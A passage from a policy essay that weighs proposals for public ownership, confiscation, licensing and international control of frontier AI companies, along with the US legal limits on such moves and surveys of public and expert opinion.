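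Half-ownership would spread the wealth from AI, which is its strongest justification, but its effect on the four risks is uncertain. Public directors might restrain a reckless chief executive, but they might also push for faster releases because the Treasury would gain from higher sales. The government would then be regulating companies whose profits it shared, a more serious form of the conflict of interest that led Congress to split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974.

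In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose public ownership, but only if the companies fail. They would split each company in two. Research would go to public bodies like the national laboratories, under congressional oversight, and the data centres would become regulated utilities, like water and electricity suppliers. They point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories. With less competition, they argue, the country could also stop paying for rival training runs that exist to impress investors.

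When the essay appeared in August 2026, Schneier and Sanders could point to falling technology shares and doubts about whether the laboratories would ever make money. Three months later investors paid $81 billion for shares in Anthropic, so the condition for their plan looks further off. Even if it were met, the state would acquire two companies that had just lost investors' confidence, while Google, which has other sources of income, carried on. They also want the most important public models to be open. That would make abuse by the government harder to hide, but if "open" includes publishing the weights, it would remove any control over misuse.

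In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. He argues for confiscating it without waiting for a crash or compensating its owners. He describes this as a question of sovereignty and names the Defense Production Act as the means. He takes Anthropic's proposed threshold of 50 casualties as permission to kill up to 50 people. That misreads the proposal, since a limit on when officials may block a model does not excuse the harm the model does, but it shows how bad such numbers sound to people outside the industry.

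Ackerman gives strong reasons to distrust the companies but fewer to trust the government that would take over, a weakness his argument shares with the argument from nuclear weapons. He himself worries that the industry is embedding itself in the security state. Confiscation would complete that process unless Congress first set strong limits on how the executive may use AI.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes both licensing and state control. He argues that licensing protects large companies from new competitors, and he would instead address harms as they appear, using existing law such as consumer protection and product recalls. In a 2023 report on existential risk, he also argued that bans and pauses are futile because other countries will not give up AI while their adversaries develop it. His warning about licensing deserves weight because large companies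 can best afford inspectors and lawyers. But his approach suits ordinary uses of AI better than catastrophic ones, because recalls cannot retrieve published weights and courts cannot compensate victims if a disaster bankrupts the company responsible.

### What American law allows

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the government less power than Ackerman suggests. It lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other customers and direct the allocation of scarce materials and services. The original act also allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. Under the current rules, a supplier may reject an order for something it does not supply, so lawyers would dispute whether a version of Claude without its safeguards counts as an existing product.

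Presidents cannot simply take over private companies on their own authority. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no power to do so without authorization from Congress.

Congress could authorize a takeover, but the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for private property, normally its market value. For Anthropic alone that would be more than $1 trillion, over five times the $200 billion that Schneier and Sanders give as the annual federal research budget. Confiscation without payment would need a constitutional amendment or a Supreme Court willing to abandon settled law. Schneier and Sanders avoid most of this difficulty because a failed company would cost little to buy.

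Model weights probably count as property too. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property for which the government must pay. It also held that a company is not owed payment for the use of data it submitted to obtain a licence, if it knew beforehand how officials could use the data. A licensing law that stated its terms in advance could therefore give the government extensive access to models without compensation, which is a considerable legal advantage over government ownership.

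A government can buy weights and data centres but cannot compel the staff to stay. Schneier and Sanders accept that researchers unhappy with civil-service pay would leave. The main federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year, far less than leading AI researchers earn. The laboratory model would partly solve this problem, since the people who design warheads at Los Alamos work for a contractor rather than the civil service. But staff may also leave for reasons other than pay. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within days. Staff who objected to a seizure could do the same, and a model without the people who improve it would fall behind within months.

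### International control

All these plans concern one country, and each is weaker if developers elsewhere carry on as before. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes four institutions that would build on one another, two of them modelled on nuclear institutions.

1. Countries would regulate frontier AI at home. They would use computing power to decide which models to cover, and could require approval before training and before release.
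2. An international agency would check that each country's rules met a common standard, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.
3. Under a treaty on advanced chips, members would refuse to sell them to any country without a certified system. This corresponds to the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers help with civilian nuclear power to countries that forgo the bomb.
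4. The United States and its allies would train the most advanced models in a joint public-private project.

The first three proposals would leave companies as owners and builders, while the joint project would take over building frontier models. Like any merger of developers, it should ease the race among its members and improve security. It would also make abuse by one leader harder, but only if several governments had to agree on how to use the models. In a project led by the United States, the American president might hold the only copy of the models.

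The chip treaty has the firmest basis because few companies can make the best chips. It would also be the hardest part for China to accept, since it would formalize restrictions that China already resents. If China remained outside the treaty, it would have more reason to build its own chip supply. Thierer thinks a global AI regulator would be unwise and unlikely to work. The nuclear precedent gives some support to each side. The International Atomic Energy Agency has lasted since 1957, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted it only after both had the bomb, and neither let it inspect their weapons.

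### What the public and experts prefer

Several surveys have asked who should develop AI or set its rules. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed the American public in 2018, and Zhang and colleagues asked AI researchers similar questions in 2019. Jonas Schuett and colleagues surveyed specialists in AI safety and governance in 2023. The Pew Research Center compared the views of the public and experts in 2024, and Gallup asked the public about the trade-off between safety rules and speed in 2025.

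| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe, June 2018 | 2,000 US adults | How much confidence do you have in each group to develop AI in the public's best interests? | University researchers (50%) and the US military (49%) came first |
| Zhang and colleagues, autumn 2019 | 524 machine-learning researchers | How much do you trust each group to shape AI in the public interest? | High trust in scientific and international bodies, moderate in most Western technology companies, low in militaries |
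| Schuett and colleagues, 2023 | 51 experts | Should laboratories commission outside audits before deploying powerful models? | 98% agreed |
| Pew, August to October 2024 | 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts | Which worries you more, the government going too far in regulating AI or not far enough? | Not far enough: 58% of the public, 56% of experts |
| Gallup, April to May 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Should the country keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly? | 80% said yes |

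Most people want more rules for AI, but in Pew's survey 62% of the public and 53% of experts had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. Similar shares, 59% and 55%, doubted that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Together, these views make a stronger case for independent audits than for self-regulation or a state takeover.

The sharpest disagreement is over the armed forces, which the public ranked near the top in 2018 and researchers near the bottom in 2019. If researchers still feel that way, a military AI project would be popular with voters but would struggle to hire them. But both surveys predate ChatGPT, and opinions may have changed a lot since the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

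No question in the table asked people to choose between company and state ownership of frontier models. The answers also measure preferences rather than risk. Americans' trust in the military is weak evidence of how well it would guard a model's weights, and experts who favour audits may be wrong about what auditors can find. A proposal that most people support is more likely to become law and to outlast the government that passes it, whether or not it reduces the risk of catastrophe.
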